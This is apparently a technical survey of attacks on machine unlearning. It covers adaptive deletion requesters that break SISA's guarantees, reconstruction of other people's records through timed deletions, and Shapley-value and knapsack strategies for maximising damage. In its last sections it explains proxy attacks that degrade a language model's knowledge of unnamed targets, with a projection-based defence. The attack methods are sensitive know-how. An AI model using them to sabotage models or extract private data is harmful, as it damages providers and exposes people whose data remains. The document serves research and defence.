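A requester is non-adaptive if it ignores the published outputs, which is equivalent to fixing its list of deletion requests before the game starts. A requester that looks only at the original model before choosing its requests is therefore adaptive. This definition of adaptive is broader than the usual picture, in which the adversary sees the effect of each deletion before choosing the next.

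The operator achieves $(\alpha, \beta, \gamma)$-unlearning if, for every dataset, requester and step, the following holds with probability at least $1-\gamma$ over the requests. For every set $E$ of possible models,

$$\Pr\big[\theta_t \in E \mid u_1, \ldots, u_t\big] \le e^{\alpha}\,\Pr\big[A(D_t) \in E\big] + \beta.$$

The left side is the probability of a result for someone who knows the requests, and the right side limits it based on the probability of the same result under fresh retraining. The limit applies in only one direction because Gupta and colleagues are not concerned if an observer becomes more confident that the operator retrained.

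### Why SISA's guarantee fails

SISA assigns records to shards at random. If the deletion requests don't depend on the assignment, the remaining records are still spread at random, as if the operator had started again with the smaller dataset. SISA is therefore exact for a list of requests fixed in advance. But the system's predictions depend on the assignment, so a requester who sees them learns something about which records share a shard. If the requester uses that information to choose deletions, the remaining records are no longer spread at random.

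Gupta and colleagues construct an extreme case with three shards and two copies of every training record. Each shard's model is a lookup table that returns the correct label for records in its shard and a blank for anything else. The system answers by majority vote. With probability 2/3, the two copies of a record are in different shards, so two models return the correct label and the system does too. Otherwise, only one model returns the correct label, and the system returns a blank.

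The requester deletes every record that the system gets right. With 300 distinct records, it deletes both copies of about 200, and the system then returns a blank for all of the remaining 100. Retraining would shuffle the copies again, and the system would then get about 67 of the 100 right. The probability that a fresh shuffle leaves all 100 pairs together is $3^{-100}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-48}$, so $\alpha$ would have to be about 110 to account for the difference.

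None of the remaining models has trained on a deleted record, so the failure comes entirely from how the remaining records are arranged. The example also shows that looking at the model can help an adversary who already has all the data but doesn't know the operator's random choices. Here the requester learns enough about those choices from one look at the labels to reduce accuracy on the remaining records from two thirds to zero.

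A system without randomness doesn't have this problem. If the operator assigns records by a hash of their contents, as Levine and Feizi do for their vote bound, and trains deterministically, then retraining produces the same shards and models regardless of who chose the deletions. Methods that draw fresh randomness after each request are also safe. Gupta and colleagues place the influence update of Guo and colleagues in this group, but that method relies on a random term from the original training, so their reasoning doesn't clearly cover it.

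Real neural networks reveal less clearly which shard each example belongs to, though they tend to be overconfident about examples they trained on. Gupta and colleagues trained SISA ensembles and published every model in them. The requester guessed that each training image belonged to the shard whose model was most confident in the correct label, then deleted the images it had assigned to half of the shards, about half of the dataset. Under full retraining, the models from the targeted shards would do worse than the others in 50% of runs. The table shows how often they did worse over 300 runs.

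| Dataset and number of shards | Correct guesses of the shard | Correct guesses by chance | Runs in which targeted shards did worse (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6 | 30.3% | 16.7% | 89–95% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 | 65.5% | 50% | 95–99% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 6 | 24.8% | 16.7% | 82–90% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 2 | 59.7% | 50% | 98–100% |
| MNIST, 6 | 20.1% | 16.7% | 85–92% |
| MNIST, 2 | 54.0% | 50% | 93–98% |

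Fashion-MNIST is a set of small pictures of clothing. On MNIST, guesses only slightly better than chance were enough to make the results clearly differ from those of retraining.

The departure doesn't measure damage. With six shards on CIFAR-10, the ensemble's accuracy fell from 57.2% to 50.7% after the requester deleted about half of the data, but Gupta and colleagues don't report the accuracy after deleting a random half.

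Hiding the individual models doesn't solve the problem either. In another test, the system published only its predicted labels for 1,000 handwritten zeros and ones. Each of the three models predicted the label of the nearest image in its shard. Deleting 200 correctly classified images produced a statistically significant difference from retraining.

### The repair through differential privacy

Gupta and colleagues' fix limits how much the published outputs reveal about the operator's random choices. It uses differential privacy, which usually protects training records, to protect the random seeds. Changing the seed for one shard must leave the probabilities of the published outputs almost unchanged.

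The requester learns about the seeds only through those outputs, so its requests also reveal little about them. Given the requests, the seeds therefore have nearly their original distribution. The guarantee for fixed lists then also applies to these requests, with weaker parameters.

To apply this to SISA, Gupta and colleagues draw each shard independently and add noise to the vote. A record appears in one shard on average but may appear in several or none, which gives an adversary another way to waste computation. With a million records and many shards, about ten records would appear in eight or more shards, and each request to delete one of them would take at least eight times as much computation as an average request.

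The proven guarantee is too weak to be useful. For $N$ shards and privacy parameter $\varepsilon$, leaving aside constants and a small failure term $\delta$, the theorem gives

$$\alpha \approx \varepsilon^2 N, \qquad \beta = \gamma \approx e^{-\varepsilon^2 N/2}.$$

Reducing $\beta$ to 5% requires $\varepsilon^2 N = 6$, which allows some outcomes to be about 400 times as likely as under retraining. With $\varepsilon^2 N = 1$, that factor falls to 2.7 but $\beta$ rises to 61%. Gupta and colleagues concede that the theorem gives no useful parameters in most realistic settings.

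Every published prediction also uses up some of the privacy budget, and the operator must retrain everything when it runs out. With 24 shards, $\varepsilon = 0.5$, $\delta = 10^{-10}$ and a parameter of 0.01 for each prediction, the budget lasts for 13 predictions. Under the standard noisy vote with these settings, a class that gets all 24 votes is only about 13% more likely to be published than a class that gets none.

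In their experiments, Gupta and colleagues instead added noise to the gradients during training, in amounts far too small for the theorem. With enough noise, the 95% interval included 50% in all six cases, but the midpoint of every interval was still above 50%, so the noise probably weakened the attack without stopping it. Accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points on MNIST with two shards and by about nine points on CIFAR-10 even before any deletion, though they call the loss modest.

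### Deleted records that survive in other people's requests

A system can satisfy the adaptive definition perfectly and still reveal a deleted record. In *Forget Unlearning*, Chourasia and Shah (2023) consider an adversary that sees only what the operator publishes after the deletion, but knows how the requester reacts to a published model.

Their main example uses medians and lets the requester replace records as well as delete them. With salaries of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70, for instance, the published median is 50. The requester replaces the 30 and the 70 with two more 50s. The person who earned 50 then withdraws, and a salary of 90 replaces theirs. The operator recomputes the median of 40, 50, 50, 60 and 90 and again publishes 50. The adversary learns the deleted salary, even though the operator retrained perfectly at every step.

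In general, the requester overwrites randomly chosen records with the published median. Once it has replaced one record from above the median and one from below, the median stays the same when the owner of the original median record leaves. If that owner leaves at step $i$, the attack succeeds with probability at least $1 - (1/2)^{i-3}$, which is over 99% for $i = 10$.

Deletions alone can have the same effect. Suppose an operator publishes the sum of its records, and people then delete all negative records if the sum is negative and all positive ones otherwise. The dataset $\{-2, -1, 2\}$ has the sum $-1$, so only 2 remains. The dataset $\{-2, 1, 2\}$ has the sum 1, so only $-2$ remains. An observer can tell from the final sum whether the dataset contained $-1$ or 1, though that record has been deleted in both cases.

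One can object that the median was already public and that a requester working for the adversary could have passed it on directly. The argument is stronger when nobody intends the leak. If a model exposes one person and many members of that person's group then have their data deleted, a later model that represents the group poorly is evidence of which group the person belonged to. Retraining can't remove this evidence, because it comes from the remaining data.

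Chourasia and Shah therefore drop the comparison with retraining. They require the updated model to be close in distribution to some random model that doesn't depend on the deleted record at all. Their definition also forbids the operator from keeping secret stored information that depends on the data. They prove that a method meets this requirement against adaptive requesters if it meets it for fixed lists and also protects the remaining records with differential privacy. If the two guarantees have parameters $\varepsilon_{dd}$ and $\varepsilon_{dp}$, a requester who sees $p$ published models weakens the result to

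$$\varepsilon_{dd} + p\,\varepsilon_{dp}.$$

When both parameters are 0.1, making twenty models visible raises the total from 0.1 to 2.1. This privacy guarantee covers the training records, whereas Gupta and colleagues' guarantee covers the random seeds.

Some privacy for the remaining records is also necessary. If a published model lets the requester distinguish two versions of a record, the requester can encode which version was used in the remaining data, and the adversary can infer it from a later model. If the requester and the adversary each succeed with advantage $a$ over guessing, the whole attack has advantage $a^2$.

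The ban on stored information addresses another leak, which can occur without adaptive requests. In Chourasia and Shah's example, an operator publishes noisy counts and adds a small amount that depends on past deletions. Each count on its own is close to what retraining would give, but they claim that an adversary who sees enough counts can identify a deleted record.

Their proof shows only that the worst-case likelihood ratio grows without bound. The record changes the $j$-th count by $1/j$, which shrinks so fast that, at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, an adversary who saw infinitely many counts could choose correctly between two candidate records at most about 53% of the time. Their conclusion is still right, because a simpler design does leak. If the operator remembers one bit about a deleted record and adds it to every later count, each count satisfies the same limit, but averaging about 3,000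 of them identifies the bit correctly 97% of the time.

### Recovering records that nobody deleted

Cohen and colleagues point out that Chourasia and Shah's definition judges each published output separately. Suppose an operator first publishes a random string of bits. When someone deletes a record, the operator publishes the string again, flipping each bit where the record has a 1. Each string alone is random, but comparing the two reveals the record. Chourasia and Shah deliberately exclude such comparisons, arguing that the right to be forgotten doesn't cover information published before the request.

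As with Alice's salary, a deletion can expose people whose data remains, even with a standard algorithm such as $k$-means, which divides points into clusters and publishes the average of each. Take the points 0, 1, 2, 5, 7, 8 and 12, which form two clusters with averages 2 and 9. The attacker owns the 12 and deletes it. The right-hand average falls, the 5 moves to the right-hand cluster, and the published averages become 1 and 6.67. An attacker who knows that the left-hand cluster shrank from four points to three can calculate that its sum fell from 8 to 3, so the point that left is 5. Cohen and colleagues show how an attacker can often work out the cluster sizes from the averages, and in simulations their attack recovered other people's points several times in a run.

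Their attack that recovers almost the whole dataset relies on a specially built task. In its simplest version, the records are numbers from 1 to $n$. Other people hold half of these numbers, one copy each, and the attacker holds $3n$ copies of every number. The operator publishes a noisy count of the numbers whose total copies in the dataset leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. One record can change this count by at most one, so a little noise makes a single release private.

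To find out how many numbers in some group belong to other people, the attacker deletes two of its copies of each number in the group. Its remaining copies of each leave remainder 1, so each number in the group now counts only if somebody else holds it too. The published count is then the answer plus noise. The attacker then deletes one more copy of each and can ask about another group. After about $n$ questions, a known method reconstructs almost all of the other records, provided the noise is well below $\sqrt{n}$.

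This attack needs $3n^2$ records to recover $n/2$. To reduce this number, Cohen and colleagues build the questions into the task. The operator answers one batch of questions at a time, and the number of special marker records in the dataset determines which one. The attacker owns only markers and deletes them one by one to step through the batches. The attacker needs $3cb$ markers, where $b$ is the number of batches and $c$ is the error that the task tolerates in counting markers.

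The number of deletions can grow arbitrarily slowly with the size of the dataset, because $b$ can, but the number can still be large. With $c = 20$ and 10,000 batches, the attacker needs 600,000 markers. The task is also artificial, so the result doesn't show that ordinary models leak this much.

The attacker deletes its markers in a fixed order, so the leak comes entirely from seeing every output. A guarantee against adaptive requests therefore doesn't help.

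Cohen and colleagues propose a definition that protects the people who stay. Let $z_0$ be the first published output, $y_1, \ldots, y_k$ the deleted records and $z_i$ the output after $i$ deletions. A system is $k$-undeleted-safe if some simulator, which knows only the first output and the deleted records, can imitate the whole sequence:

$$\mathrm{Sim}(z_0, y_1, \ldots, y_k) \approx (z_0, z_1, \ldots, z_k).$$

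An attacker limited to $k$ deletions then learns nothing about the other records beyond what it already knew from the first output and its own records. This basic version covers lists of deletions fixed in advance. A stronger version lets the attacker choose the order of its deletions as it goes, and the strongest also lets it choose which records to take over.

A published sum meets the definition, because anyone can subtract the deleted records. An operator can also publish a noisy sum once and subtract each deleted record exactly, so the error doesn't grow with the number of deletions. The exact median doesn't meet the definition, but an operator can keep private approximate counts of the records in each range, subtract deleted records from those counts and estimate the median from the result. The same approach works for any model that depends only on a small set of sums over the data,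 a condition that deep networks don't meet.

The definition doesn't require the operator to delete anything, so a system that publishes one result and ignores every request satisfies it. The definition therefore has to be combined with a requirement to delete. It also allows for the possibility that people may expose their own records by leaving, since the difference between the sums published before and after a removal is the removed record.

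### Requests sent all at once or one at a time

An adversary that wants to damage the model must decide whether to wait to see each update. *Static and Sequential Malicious Attacks in the Context of Selective Forgetting*, a 2023 conference paper by Zhao, Qian and colleagues, studies both approaches. Its static adversary uses the model's weights to choose a set of training records and requests all the deletions together, so that the updated model assigns certain test inputs to a class the adversary has chosen.

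This attack succeeded 98% to 100% of the time on a dataset of health surveys and 74% to 82% of the time on CIFAR-10 with four methods that adjust the weights directly. Random deletions succeeded at most 10% of the time. With SISA, the attack succeeded 74% of the time on the surveys and 67% on CIFAR-10, compared with 47% and 13% for random deletions. The adversary never sees an updated model, but it chooses its deletions based on the original one, so it is adaptive in Gupta and colleagues' sense and SISA's guarantee doesn't cover it.

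The sequential adversary, by contrast, owns no training data and intercepts other people's requests on their way to the operator. It sees each request and the current weights, and has to decide at once whether to interfere. It can slightly alter a record that someone adds, or turn a deletion into a modification so that an altered copy stays in the training set. It chooses when and how to interfere using a policy it learned beforehand.

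Over the course of 300 requests, this adversary moved the model's weights steadily closer to those of a target model it had prepared, while random tampering did not. The adversary came almost as close when it interfered with only some of the requests, which would make it harder to detect.

The experiments of Zhao and colleagues can't show whether an adversary does more damage by reacting to updates, because they score the static attack by its success rate and the sequential one by the distance between two sets of weights. The two adversaries also control different things. A fair comparison would give one adversary the same records and deletion budget in both conditions, and change only whether it sees the model between requests.

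### When an attacker can compare two models

An attacker can save the old model's answers and compare them with the new model's, so the two models don't have to be online at the same time. Gao, Garg and colleagues study attackers who query a model before and after perfect retraining in *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (2022). Against simple language models based on sequences of two or three words, such an attacker can recover a deleted sentence completely. Gao and colleagues consider their attacks realistic wherever the adversary has continuous access, for example to a public service.

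*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* assumes that the attacker has access to both models, while *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* assumes that it doesn't. In the published version of their 2026 paper, Cohen and colleagues discuss an attacker that starts watching after some deletions. They suggest a stricter definition for this case, in which the attacker may learn only what follows from the first output it sees and the records deleted later.

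Taking the old model offline immediately therefore stops attackers who arrive after the update and those who didn't know in advance which queries to make. It does little against someone who sends the deletion request, because that person knows an update is coming and can query the old model first. It does nothing once people have downloaded the weights. It also wouldn't stop the attack on SISA, which uses only the original model, or the median attack, which uses only a later one.

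Publishing fewer updates would help more. If the operator releases one new model for several requests, comparing it with the previous model shows only their combined effect, and a requester has fewer chances to react. In the example with 10,000 batches of questions, the attacker needs about 10,000 separate releases, which would take more than 27 years at one a day. Operators usually have some time to collect requests, since Chourasia and Shah put the typical legal deadline for erasure at about a month.

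## Knowledge of the training set: blind and informed adversaries

A blind adversary chooses deletions without knowing what the training set contains. It can ask for the removal of its own records, which it knows because it supplied them. It can pick records at random if the operator accepts requests by account number, or if the adversary can persuade enough strangers to withdraw their data. It can also name a person or an entity and leave the operator to find the matching data.

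Jasiorski and colleagues found that random removal requests do little harm if the operator retrains the model, but can ruin it if the operator updates it approximately.

A request that only names an entity requires the least knowledge. *From Anchors to Supervision* proposes a system in which a name or short description is enough, and neither the requester nor the operator needs the training data. The operator asks the model about the entity many times and keeps the people, works and events that appear in a large enough share of the answers. It then asks about those and converts the results into questions and answers for the model to unlearn. It also writes questions about neighbouring subjects that the model should still be able to answer.

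Unlearning still damages the model's knowledge of those neighbouring subjects. In a test on famous people, unlearning with negative preference optimization (NPO) lowered the model's score on questions about the named people from 0.68 to 0.33, and its score on related subjects from 0.69 to 0.40. Gradient ascent kept the score on related subjects higher (0.64) but removed little of the model's knowledge of the people (0.54). A requester who knows one name can therefore damage a model's knowledge of other subjects, but can't easily predict which ones.

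A blind adversary can't see which training examples are redundant, so it can't tell which deletions would do more damage. If a training set holds a thousand similar pictures of tabby cats, deleting one changes almost nothing, but deleting the only picture of a rare breed may stop the model from recognising that breed.

### Individual and collective requesters

*Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, by Cianfarani and Cohen, compares requesters who know the rest of the data with requesters who don't. A requester is individual if one can describe it as a score that each person calculates separately, with the highest scorer leaving first:

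$$u_t = \arg\max_{(x,y)\,\in\, D_{t-1}} s\big((x,y),\, \theta_0, \ldots, \theta_{t-1}\big).$$

Here $D_{t-1}$ is the data that remains after $t-1$ deletions, and $\theta_0, \ldots, \theta_{t-1}$ are the models so far. The score can depend on the person's own record and on the models, but not on anyone else's record. Any other requester is collective and may use the whole training set. The definition forbids ties because a requester could otherwise give everyone the same score and use the full dataset to break the ties.

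Participants in a medical study who can't contact each other would make individual requests. Cianfarani and Cohen's example of collective behaviour is a guild of romance novelists who vote on whether to withdraw all their books from a language model. The guild would know its members' books but not the rest of the training set, so it falls between blind and informed. Cianfarani and Cohen acknowledge that real groups would have these properties to varying degrees.

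In the terms of Jasiorski and colleagues, a collective requester has a fully known training set. An individual requester is blind, but it knows the distribution the data came from and is parameter-aware, because it reads the weights of every model. It can also reach every record, because this requester is a rule that all the data owners follow. To imitate it, a lone attacker would have to persuade the owners to apply the rule.

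Blind and informed requesters can both be adaptive or nonadaptive. Cianfarani and Cohen use "adaptive" more narrowly than Gupta and colleagues do in the formal game for adaptive requests. Cianfarani and Cohen still count a requester as nonadaptive if it studies the original model and then fixes its whole list of requests.

### What the counts are worth

Cianfarani and Cohen quantify the extra knowledge using a learning problem simple enough to solve exactly. The population consists of $m$ groups. Everyone in a group has the same label, 0 or 1, chosen in advance by a coin flip. The number $n_i$ of training records from group $i$ follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda_i$. If $N$ is the expected size of the training set, group $i$ makes up a share $p_i = \lambda_i/N$ of the population. The best possible learner memorises the label of every group it has seen and guesses for the rest.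 The operator retrains after each deletion.

In this problem a deletion does nothing while another record from the same group remains. Once the last one goes, the model has to guess for that group and gets half of its members wrong. If $R$ is the set of groups whose records the requester has removed completely, the error rises by

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \in R} p_i.$$

Suppose there are two equally common groups, with $N/2$ expected records each, and the requester can remove up to $N/2$ records. With $N = 1{,}000$, each group has about 500 records, give or take 22, so each has a roughly even chance of fitting within this budget. Removing a whole group raises the error by 1/4. A collective requester knows both counts and targets the smaller group. It fails only if both groups exceed the budget, which happens a quarter of the time, so its expected harm is $\tfrac{3}{4} \times \tfrac{1}{4} = \tfrac{3}{16}$,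 or 18.75 percentage points of accuracy. An individual requester has to guess which group to attack and succeeds half the time, so its expected harm is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{4} = \tfrac{1}{8}$, or 12.5 points. Knowing the data therefore multiplies the expected harm by 3/2.

The ratio stays at 3/2 if both requesters can observe the model after every deletion. The individual requester could then abandon one group and switch to the other, but switching never helps. Each deletion brings the current group closer to exhaustion, while the other group stays the same size and fewer deletions remain.

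The exact ratio depends heavily on the budget. With 550 deletions instead of 500, the individual requester succeeds about 99% of the time, and knowing the counts is worth almost nothing. With fewer deletions, it is worth more. If each group fits within the budget with probability $q$, and the budget is too small for two groups, the individual requester succeeds with probability $q$ and the collective one with probability $1-(1-q)^2$, so the ratio is $2 - q$. For $m$ equal groups it becomes

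$$\frac{1-(1-q)^m}{q},$$

which is about 9.6 for ten groups and $q = 1\%$. Cianfarani and Cohen leave open how large the ratio can get, but for nonadaptive requesters this calculation answers the question. The ratio approaches $m$ as $q$ shrinks, so in their model it has no upper limit. The largest ratios come with very little harm, however. In the ten-group case, average accuracy falls by about half a point with full knowledge and by a twentieth of a point without.

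### The knapsack problem

Choosing which groups to remove is a knapsack problem, in which the goal is to pick the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag of limited capacity. The groups are the items, their counts $n_i$ are the weights, their shares $p_i$ are the values, and the deletion budget $k$ is the capacity. A collective requester knows every weight and can find the best selection before it sends any requests.

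An individual requester faces the stochastic version of the knapsack problem, in which it learns an item's weight only by packing it. The requester starts deleting a group and learns how large the group was once the model's accuracy drops. This uses up deletions, but it can improve the next choice because the requester then knows how much of its budget is left.

Cianfarani and Cohen searched for a case where this matters and found one with three groups that make up 41%, 41% and 18% of the population. (They print the second share as 42%, which would bring the total above 100%.) The expected counts are 20.5, 20.5 and 9, and the budget is 40. The best fixed order attacks the two large groups first. An adaptive requester also begins with a large group, but continues to the other only if the first took 20 deletions or fewer. Otherwise it moves to the small group, which probably fits within the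 remaining budget. This raises the average loss of accuracy from about 31.1 to 33.1 percentage points, an adaptivity gap of 1.064. They tried only single-threshold rules, so the true gap may be larger, and they prove no upper limit.

An advantage of 6% is modest compared with the gaps known for the general problem. Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Stochastic Knapsack*, raise the largest known adaptivity gap from 1.25 to 1.37, and earlier work shows that the gap can't exceed 4. Their examples rely on specially designed weight distributions, so the figures don't apply to Poisson counts.

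They also measure the value of limited observation. In a harsher version of the problem, where overfilling the bag forfeits everything in it, a single look at the bag partway through can improve on the best fixed plan by a factor of up to 1.69. An unlearning adversary faces an easier problem, because it keeps the damage already done when it runs out of deletions. Still, given this result, publishing fewer intermediate models may not remove most of the benefit of watching them.

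If the operator retrains, the adaptivity gap is exactly 1 for the best collective requester, because that requester can plan everything in advance and the final model depends only on which records were removed. This holds for any data, any learner and any measure of performance. The argument does not carry over to approximate updates, because the order of the requests and the errors of earlier updates also affect the final model.

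### Ranking images by their value

Photographs don't come in groups with known counts, so in their experiments Cianfarani and Cohen estimate which records matter using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among those who produced it. If $h(S)$ is the test accuracy of a model trained on a set $S$, the value of record $j$ in a training set $D$ of $n$ records is

$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{j\}} \frac{h(S \cup \{j\}) - h(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}.$$

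A record's Shapley value is the average gain in accuracy from adding it to a smaller training set, with every size of set counting equally. Calculating it exactly would require training a model on every subset of the data. Cianfarani and Cohen instead extract features from the last layer of the trained network and calculate Shapley values for a much simpler classifier, which labels each image by its ten nearest neighbours.

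They trained ResNet-18 networks on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, reaching about 88% accuracy, and removed 9,000 images in batches of 1,000. The table shows the average accuracy over four trials when the operator retrained from scratch.

| How the requester chose | What it knew of the data | Accuracy after 9,000 deletions |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Nothing | 83.2% |
| Shapley values from a separate sample | 25,000 similar images | Slightly higher than random |
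| Shapley values, calculated once | The whole training set | 81.6% |
| Shapley values, recalculated after each batch | The whole training set | 62.7% |

An adversary who knew every training image but used a single ranking did only 1.6 points more damage than random deletion, even though more than a third of the data had been deleted. Recalculating the ranking added another 18.9 points.

The requester in the second row is the individual version. It follows an idea from *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* (Ghorbani, Kim and Zou, 2020), which defines a record's value as its average Shapley value over many datasets from the same source, so that the value doesn't depend on one fixed collection. Cianfarani and Cohen had only 25,000 spare images, enough for one such dataset, so their estimates were noisy. An adversary with more data could average out the noise, so the poor result is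 little evidence of how much damage a blind adversary with plenty of similar images could do.

Two further requesters represent people with ordinary motives. One consists of people who don't want the model to be right about them, so those whose records it classifies most confidently leave first. In the other, people leave first if an attacker could most easily tell that their records were in the training set. Under retraining, both did roughly as much damage as random deletion, and watching the updated models made almost no difference. (The printed definition of the first ranks records in opposite directions in its fixed and adaptive versions, so that comparison may not be reliable.)

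### Why recalculating helps when the gap is 1

The 18.9-point gain from an "adaptive" requester is consistent with the theorem that a collective requester gains nothing from adapting, because the theorem compares the best possible requesters and a Shapley ranking is not the best possible. Cianfarani and Cohen prove this with a dataset of three records. Group $a$ makes up a third of the population and has one training record, and group $b$ makes up two thirds and has two. All three records have a Shapley value of 1/6. With a single deletion, removing the record from $a$ raises the error by 1/6, while removing one from $b$ does nothing because the group's other record remains. A requester who breaks the tie at random therefore does, on average, a third of the possible harm.

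In the same example with two deletions, a requester who ranks the records once and breaks ties at random raises the error by 4/18 on average. A requester who recalculates after the first deletion raises it by 5/18 on average, because once one record from $b$ is deleted, the value of the other doubles to 1/3 and the requester deletes it too. A requester who chooses the best pair deletes both records from $b$ and raises the error by 6/18. All three requesters can work out their choices from the data alone.

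The same is true of the recalculating requester in the image experiment. Its formal definition uses only the remaining images, not the models the operator produces. Someone with the full training set could run the procedure independently, training networks as needed, and submit the list of 9,000 images all at once. By Cianfarani and Cohen's definition, that requester is nonadaptive. The 18.9 points therefore measure the benefit of a better calculation. An operator who retrained only once, after collecting all the requests, would get no protection from the delay.

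Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, explain why ranking once can go so wrong. In linear regression, every record has a leverage $h$, which measures how strongly its own value pulls the model's prediction for it. If the data contains $c$ copies of a record, removing all of them has

$$\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

times the effect of removing one. For three copies with a leverage of 0.3 each, this comes to 21. A ranking based on single removals sees three records of minor importance and may pass over the most harmful deletion available. The opposite can also happen, when two records are each influential but removing both does less than removing one.

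Rescoring the remaining records after every removal deals with some of these interactions. Hu, Hu and colleagues found that this selected more influential sets than a single ranking did at every set size they tried, in two small tabular datasets and in a simple network for handwritten digits. But the method still fails if the most influential single record doesn't belong to the most influential set, because it selects that record first and never reverses the choice.

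For some simple statistics, *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) gives a method for calculating exactly which set of records has the greatest effect when removed. It reports that greedy selection usually comes close to that effect, though often with different records. The method doesn't cover deep networks, so there may well be 9,000 images whose removal would push accuracy far below 62.7%.

### When the operator doesn't retrain

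Cianfarani and Cohen repeated the test with two approximate methods. One of them, Relabel, continues training the network on the original images, but with random labels on those it should forget. The results resembled those of retraining, and the requester who recalculated Shapley values again did by far the most damage. Requesters with ordinary motives who watched the updates did less damage than random deletion.

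With SCRUB, which keeps the network close to the original, accuracy fell little or not at all. After about 3,000 deletions, recalculated Shapley values did slightly more harm than fixed ones. Cianfarani and Cohen suggest that methods like SCRUB may resist adaptive requesters better. However, a model retrained without the 9,000 most valuable images, by the fixed ranking, would be more than six points less accurate. If SCRUB's network has not lost that much accuracy, it has probably kept much of what it learned from the deleted images.

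The value of knowing the data therefore depends on how the operator unlearns. If the operator retrains the model, an adversary has to know which records the model can't replace. An adversary that exploits the side effects of an approximate update needs to know about the model instead.

### Proxy requests against language models

The proxy attack of Li and colleagues harms a target without naming it in any removal request. The adversary has no training data and relies entirely on knowledge of the model to look for proxies, which are removable entities whose internal representations overlap with the target's.

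To find them, the adversary inserts each name into the same set of questions, runs the model and reads its internal activity at the name, layer by layer. Raw activity vectors all point in similar directions, whatever the name, so comparing them directly tells the adversary little. It therefore whitens them. If $h_e$ is the vector for entity $e$ at one layer and $C$ is the covariance matrix of all the vectors there, the overlap between $e$ and $e'$ is

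$$\rho(e, e') = \cos\big(C^{-1/2} h_e,\; C^{-1/2} h_{e'}\big).$$

Li and colleagues count two entities as overlapping if $\rho$ reaches 0.9 in at least one layer. They discard pairs that overlap in only one or two layers, since these overlaps are often coincidental. They also discard entities that overlap with almost everything, because removing them would damage the whole model and not just the target. The adversary then requests the deletion of the remaining entities with the highest overlap.

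They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with up to 100,000 removable entities from Wikidata. The targets came from collections of general facts, medical terms and descriptions of demographic groups. A larger model graded answers about each entity from 0 to 1. In the worst case, gradient ascent on the proxies lowered Llama's score on demographic groups from 0.85 to 0.28, while its score on unrelated entities fell only from 0.74 to 0.65. Across all twelve combinations of model, subject and unlearning method, scores fell by an average of 0.33 for targets and 0.08 for unrelated entities.

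By comparison, a blind adversary that named the same number of removable entities at random lowered the targets' scores by only 0.05 on average. Knowing the model therefore made the requests more than six times as harmful to the targets, without any knowledge of the training set.

The damage can be hard to notice because the model often still answers fluently. After one attack, it described Australia as a 2008 science-fiction film. A provider checking whether unlearning worked would test the proxies, find that the model had forgotten them, and report success.

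Li and colleagues attribute the harm to overlapping representations, and the comparison with random requests supports this explanation. Their direct measurements support it less clearly. For 30 matched pairs of target and proxy, the overlap was almost perfect when the model processed the names alone. When the names appeared in questions, it averaged only 0.26, compared with 0.13 between targets and unrelated entities. They also argue that a reviewer couldn't guess the target from the proxies, because the names share few letter sequences and are only moderately similar in meaning, at 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the same figure for random pairs of names, it's hard to tell whether 0.66 is moderate.

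### Weights, substitutes and the size of the pool

Li and colleagues tested how well a substitute can replace the weights of Qwen2.5-7B by planning attacks on it with two models from the same family, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 14 billion. The table shows how much the targets' scores fell.

| Subject and unlearning method | Target model's own weights | 14B substitute | 3B substitute | Random proxies |
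|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts, gradient ascent | 0.145 | 0.160 | 0.132 | 0.043 |
| General facts, NPO | 0.155 | 0.148 | 0.139 | 0.055 |
| Medical terms, gradient ascent | 0.242 | 0.253 | 0.168 | 0.072 |
| Medical terms, NPO | 0.358 | 0.288 | 0.090 | 0.085 |
| Demographic groups, gradient ascent | 0.276 | 0.243 | 0.096 | 0.063 |
| Demographic groups, NPO | 0.273 | 0.232 | 0.112 | 0.055 |

On average, the larger substitute achieved about 90% of the effect of the real weights and the smaller one about half. For medical terms with NPO, the smaller substitute did barely better than random names. Keeping the weights secret therefore offers limited protection if the provider has released another model from the same family, especially a larger one. Li and colleagues didn't test substitutes from a different family, which are all an outsider would have if the provider had never released a model.

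The size of the removable pool mainly affects how many targets an adversary can attack. With 10,000 removable entities, the search found proxies for 273 medical targets and 63 demographic ones. With 100,000, it found proxies for 1,069 medical targets and 86 demographic ones. The damage to each target didn't keep growing with the pool. A provider that restricts what people may ask to remove would protect many medical terms but leave most of the vulnerable demographic groups exposed.

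The number of proxies matters more on some models than on others. On Llama, one proxy lowered a demographic target's score by 0.12 and sixteen lowered it by 0.42, so each additional request did less on average than the first. On Qwen, the drop stayed between 0.12 and 0.13 from eight proxies onward. An adversary limited to one deletion per target can still do some harm.

The provider's own settings matter at least as much. Li and colleagues varied the length of unlearning on Llama from one pass over the proxies to eight. With gradient ascent, the loss grew from 0.07 to 0.86 on the targets and from 0.03 to 0.80 on the proxies. The targets, which nobody had named, were affected slightly more than the proxies in the request. The provider can't avoid this damage by unlearning more gently, because it would then fail to remove what the requester was entitled to have removed.

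### Repairing the target without restoring the proxies

Li and colleagues propose a defence that lets the provider accept every legitimate request and repair the side effects. The provider keeps a list of entities to protect and, when a request arrives, runs the same overlap search between the request and the list to identify the entities at risk. The provider doesn't need to guess whether the requester is hostile, and the defence also covers ordinary users, who can submit harmful proxies by accident.

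After unlearning, the provider trains the model further on the entities at risk and on unrelated ones. At the same time it continues gradient ascent on the requested entities and pushes their representations away from those of the protected ones. The difficulty is that restoring a protected entity tends to bring back a proxy that overlaps with it. If $g_V$ is the gradient of the loss on the protected entities and $g_U$ the gradient on the requested ones, the provider therefore replaces $g_V$ with

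$$g_V - \max\left(0,\; \frac{\langle g_V, g_U\rangle}{\|g_U\|^2}\right) g_U.$$

This removes the part of the repair that would also help the model remember the proxies, and leaves the repair unchanged if the two gradients already point in opposing directions.

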